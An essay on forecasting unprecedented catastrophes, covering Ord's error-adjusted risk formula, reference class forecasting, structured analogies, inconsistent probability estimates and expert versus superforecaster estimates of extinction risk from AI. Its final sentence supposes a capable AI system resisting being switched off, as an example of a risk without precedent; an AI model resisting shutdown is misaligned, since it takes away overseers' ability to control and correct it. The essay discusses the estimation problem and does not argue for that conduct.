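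P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that if it is, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, whatever the report concluded:

| Chance according to the report | Overall chance | Share due to a possible error |
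|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | Almost 100% |

The last row is plausible. Giddings and Mangano published no probability for a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. Beyond a certain point, we have to make the argument more reliable, because making the calculated risk smaller no longer makes us safer.

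Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of the rate of serious errors. They cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Errors can lie in the theory, in the model that applies it, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 million because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

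Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the LHC. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the overall chance of disaster has to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given that it was unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They think it overly bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

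That figure is the weak point of their case. An error in a proof that something is safe does not make the thing dangerous. If Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake about white dwarfs, the Earth would be in danger only if space has extra dimensions of the right size, Hawking radiation does not exist, and black holes lose their charge anyway. The last two conditions are hard to reconcile, because physicists expect black holes to lose charge through much the same quantum process as Hawking radiation. If that process does not occur, the black holes should stay charged, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them. A figure far below 0.15% therefore seems reasonable, but nobody can calculate it, because it is the probability of an unprecedented event given that our best argument about that event is wrong.

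Ord and colleagues accept that independent arguments help, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for offering several. They also answer the objection that their formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so disaster seems just as likely if the pencil isn't dropped, and the two risks cancel. They then consider the objection that their own argument might be wrong, and reply that even someone 90% sure it is wrong should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

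The formula averages over rival accounts, as we must for any hazard with a disputed mechanism, with "the argument is unsound" standing in for every account not considered in the argument. When a credible rival account gives a much higher risk, a careful calculation of a tiny risk has little effect on the average. The formula does not help us choose between the accounts.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe step by step does not remove the problem either. Some virologists alter influenza viruses in the laboratory to learn how they might become more dangerous to people. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that this work will start a pandemic. Both multiply the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads, yet they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. If one person's estimate of each of two steps is 3,000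 times another's, their results differ nine-million-fold.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that we have to use such rough figures anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares the risk from AI to the risk to Challenger, whose engineers also lacked a large set of trials, and says the cases differ in degree. That is true of the trials, but the engineers had physical evidence of the mechanism as well. On earlier flights they had seen hot gas leak past the rubber seals in the booster rockets, with the worst leak on the coldest launch. People who disagree about AI risk also disagree about which of today's failures, if any, are early signs of a catastrophe.

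## How well people forecast from past cases

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied whether people predict fairly ordinary events better when they look at similar past cases. Researchers can check these forecasts against what happened, whereas they have no record of human extinctions to use in checking an estimate of that risk.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. The members wrote down how long they expected to take, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team slightly weaker than most. The team carried on and finished eight years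 later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

When the members wrote down their guesses, they took the inside view, predicting from the details of the case at hand. The question to the expert prompted an outside view, a prediction from the results of similar cases. The expert already knew how similar cases had turned out but had still guessed much the same as everyone else.

An inside view also draws on past experience, but applies it to the parts of a plan rather than the whole. Sometimes it is the better guide. For example, astronomers who have tracked an asteroid can predict its path better from its own orbit than from the average for all asteroids. The outside view helps most when people understand their own case less well than they think.

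### Roads, railways and reactors

Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, compared the forecast costs of transport projects with their final costs, after allowing for inflation. On average, every type of project cost more than forecast, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg blames optimism, along with deliberate understatement by people who want their project funded, because if planners had only lacked good data, about as many projects should have come in under budget as over.

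In 2004 the UK Department for Transport adopted a method called reference class forecasting. Planners find the past projects most like theirs, see how far those went over budget, and add enough to their own estimate to cover the risk. Of 172 completed road projects, 80% had gone over by 32% or less, so a planner who adds 32% to the estimate for a new road should have about a 20% chance of going over budget.

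| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Addition for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

The first project to use these figures was a tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners had estimated £255 million and added 25%, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers who applied the rail figures estimated that a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough and that £400 million had an 80% chance. The city later combined parts of two planned lines into one, so there is no final cost to compare with these estimates.

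Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers on the method and found that it usually beats conventional estimates, but only when the past projects are similar enough to the new one. In a study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank had financed, using the method would have stopped some bad dams, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs.

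These studies compare roads with other roads and dams with other dams, so they provide little evidence about events without precedent. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes outside the range of past cases, and that choosing a reference class is harder for an unfamiliar technology.

People may also be too quick to decide that their case has no precedent. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun. The estimated risk of going at least 76% over budget rose from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top. Flyvbjerg and colleagues then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated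 seven or more, and found some for every one. One manager had given the top rating to the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed the same package in nearly 1,000 other places.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that managers who believe their project is unique don't learn from others and so overspend. Their data fit this explanation but do not establish it, because the managers rated their projects' uniqueness after the work was over, and a manager whose costs had doubled might well have decided that no other project was like it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that they cannot statistically rule this out. The search for precedents is better evidence that managers exaggerate how unusual their projects are, although its result depends on how loosely one describes a project.

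Flyvbjerg once made the same mistake. A Swedish official asked him what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear power plants and store the waste for centuries. Hardly anyone had ever dismantled a reactor as planned, and Flyvbjerg said he couldn't help. But the official noticed that consultants had estimated a lower risk of cost overruns for this work than Flyvbjerg's data showed for roads and railways, which people have long been building. That made no sense, so the government used the transport figures as a minimum and planned to adjust them later.

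The Swedish method is the most useful idea in this research for anyone who faces an unprecedented event. It requires only that a slow, unfamiliar job, such as building a reactor, is at least as likely to go over budget as a quick, familiar one, such as building a road. That is much easier to believe than that the two jobs are alike. The method gives only a lower limit on the risk, and it needs a familiar case that is clearly safer than the new one. People disagree about whether any familiar technology meets that condition for a question such as whether AI will cause human extinction.

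### Conflicts, investments and films

Building projects can be compared with many similar past projects. Disputes between people are less alike, and Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether past cases help there too. They asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Some experts gave their opinion. Others listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then used these ratings and matches to produce a forecast.

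| Method | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, by experts who knew at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. The improvement to 46% is good evidence that the procedure helps, since the conflicts were the same. The 60% is harder to interpret, because those experts may have known more about conflicts in general or had more ordinary conflicts to predict. Either way, forecasters did best where they had close cases to draw on. When an event is the first of its kind, few people can list two good analogies, and nobody has direct experience of a very close one.

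The number of cases also matters. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied the decisions of private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them at a profit. Using a whole reference class of past investments gave better results than using a few cases the investor happened to know well. We would expect this if cases are often familiar because they were memorable successes or failures.

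Lovallo and colleagues also forecast film revenue by giving more weight to the most similar past cases. Suppose three earlier films made $20 million, $50 million and $200 million, and we rate their similarity to a new film at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. An ordinary average predicts $90 million. Weighting each film by its similarity predicts about $43 million, because the $200 million film is the least similar. In their test, this method predicted revenue better than standard statistical formulas.

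Companies and films are plentiful, and each new one differs from the rest only in its details. None of these studies used an event of a kind that had never happened. They show that people neglect useful past cases, but not how much past cases help a forecast when they match the new event poorly.

### Probabilities that cannot all be right

People can estimate an event's probability even when they know of no similar past cases, and psychologists have tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, recruited 39 people online and gave them 16 pairs of possible events, such as Honda going bankrupt in 2012 and Ford going bankrupt by the end of 2013. The participants estimated the chance of each event and the chance that both would happen.

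The three numbers have to obey two rules. The chance of both events cannot be higher than the chance of either one. The chance that at least one event happens, which is the sum of the two separate chances minus the chance of both, cannot be more than 100%. Someone who gives the two events chances of 70% and 75%, and gives both together a chance of 40%, breaks the second rule, because 70% + 75% − 40% is 105%.

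The participants broke a rule of probability 56% of the time. Three percentages picked at random would break one about 83% of the time, so people did better than chance, but not impressively. On average they put the chance that the United States would adopt open borders at 15%, the chance that it would make English its official language at 46%, and the chance of both at 26%. Khemlani and colleagues found that people tended to put the chance of both events about halfway between their estimates for each.

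Such mistakes can cost money. Suppose someone will pay £26 for a ticket worth £100 if both things happen, and will accept £15 for a ticket worth £100 if the borders open. A trader who takes both deals gains £11 at once and cannot lose it, because the trader owes £100 only if both things happen, and would then collect £100 on the other ticket.

Khemlani and colleagues suggest that people also choose an intermediate estimate when past cases conflict. Most American presidents who seek re-election win, but few win during a recession, so someone asked in 2012 about Barack Obama's chances might have chosen a figure between the two rates. No rule of probability supports this habit, because the figures for two groups don't determine the figure for people who belong to both, as with Venn's Englishman with tuberculosis.

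In a second experiment, with 18 people, estimates broke a rule 68% of the time when given as percentages and 34% of the time when chosen from seven phrases such as "highly improbable". Part of the improvement comes from the coarser scale, which hides small inconsistencies.

These results don't show that one-off events have no probabilities. The participants roughly agreed on which events were more likely, and anyone can check whether three numbers are consistent with two rules. But consistent numbers can still be badly wrong, and the experiments did not test accuracy, which requires forecasters with a track record.

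### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see what good forecasters thought about the greatest dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in forecasting events a few months or years ahead.

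The tournament ran from June to October. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, and later in mixed teams. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. If the two groups disagreed because each knew things the other didn't, months of discussion with money at stake should have brought their forecasts closer together.

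The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the typical expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the typical superforecaster's was 1%. They disagreed most about AI, estimating the chance that it would cause extinction at about 3% and 0.38% respectively. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

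Karger and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that people look for evidence that supports their own side when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. Another is that the two groups treated the same facts as equally probable on both views, in which case they should go on disagreeing under Bayes' rule. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both cases people hear the arguments and keep their forecasts.

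The gap also does not show which side was right. People who choose to study extinction probably worry about it more than most, so the experts may have started with high estimates. The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions that resolve quickly, most of which have many precedents. The tournament also scored people on how well they predicted the other participants' answers. In both groups, those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk, but someone can be good at predicting other people's opinions without knowing more than they do about extinction.

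### What the forecasters missed

The participants also answered questions about the near future, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to the progress that actually occurred:

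| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results are evidence about whose judgment of AI was better. Each was two to four times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, we could multiply the four ratios and get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But they are not independent, because faster progress in AI than people expected would raise all four scores together. The true ratio must therefore be a good deal less than 65 to 1, and might be little more than the 4 to 1 from the Olympiad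 result alone.

The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Someone who had concluded from the AI results that every technology arrives early would have forecast badly here.

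Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the present trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

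How strongly this result supports relying on the past depends heavily on which questions people ask. Many of the 38 were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change does well on such questions but always misses an event that happens for the first time. For example, no AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2022, so the rule would have predicted that none would reach it by 2025. The average score is therefore a poor measure of how the rule performs on unprecedented events. The trend rule can predict a first-time event, such as a rising score passing a level it has never reached, but only if the process behind the trend continues as before.

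The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust by checking who was right about the near future. It found almost no relation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This is not surprising, since there were only 38 questions and few were closely connected with extinction.

A question that closes in 2030 may separate the groups better: will the philosopher Nick Bostrom say by then that artificial general intelligence exists? The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of AI by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.1 to one, since both groups thought it unlikely. Even a clear result would be evidence only of how fast AI had advanced, and someone could be right about that and wrong about the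 danger.

### Choosing the cases that suit

Anyone who uses past cases can choose the ones that give the answer they want. With Greece and the euro, for example, someone with a stake in the answer could easily have found a class of cases that suited them. Sometimes people manipulate the method itself. Cantarelli and colleagues cite warnings in other studies that sponsors may deliberately submit a low estimate because they know officials will add to it later.

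Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Lovallo and colleagues recommend gathering a large pool of cases first and then choosing among them by criteria stated in advance, so that nobody uses too few cases or only favourable ones.
- Another proposal is to measure how similar past projects are to the new one in cost, duration and scope, and drop those that differ too much.
- Flyvbjerg wants independent reviewers to check forecasts, and penalties for people who repeatedly mislead.

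These remedies should work reasonably well for a railway. Planners agree that cost and length matter, and a reviewer can find out what earlier railways cost. The remedies work less well for an unprecedented event, because people have to agree which similarities matter before they can write criteria or measure anything. In the argument about AI, choosing the criteria first also doesn't prevent bias, because both sides already know which past cases favour them and which answer each criterion will give.

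*The uniqueness trap* (Flyvbjerg and others, Harvard Business Review, 2025) suggests that people who can find nothing like their project should break it into parts that do have precedents. The leaders of the Apollo programme thought about the first Moon landing this way, insisting that hundreds of earlier American and Soviet spaceflights had already provided the basic knowledge and technology. The Shuttle's engineers also knew most of its parts well, and their estimate of its risk proved far better than the managers'.

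Forecasters can combine the outside and inside views by breaking an event into parts, using the outside view to estimate each part and the inside view to join them. This fails when an essential part has no past cases either. There are past cases of software faults, companies ignoring warnings and governments reacting too slowly, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a very capable AI system is to resist being switched off. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of all the steps still has to supply that one.
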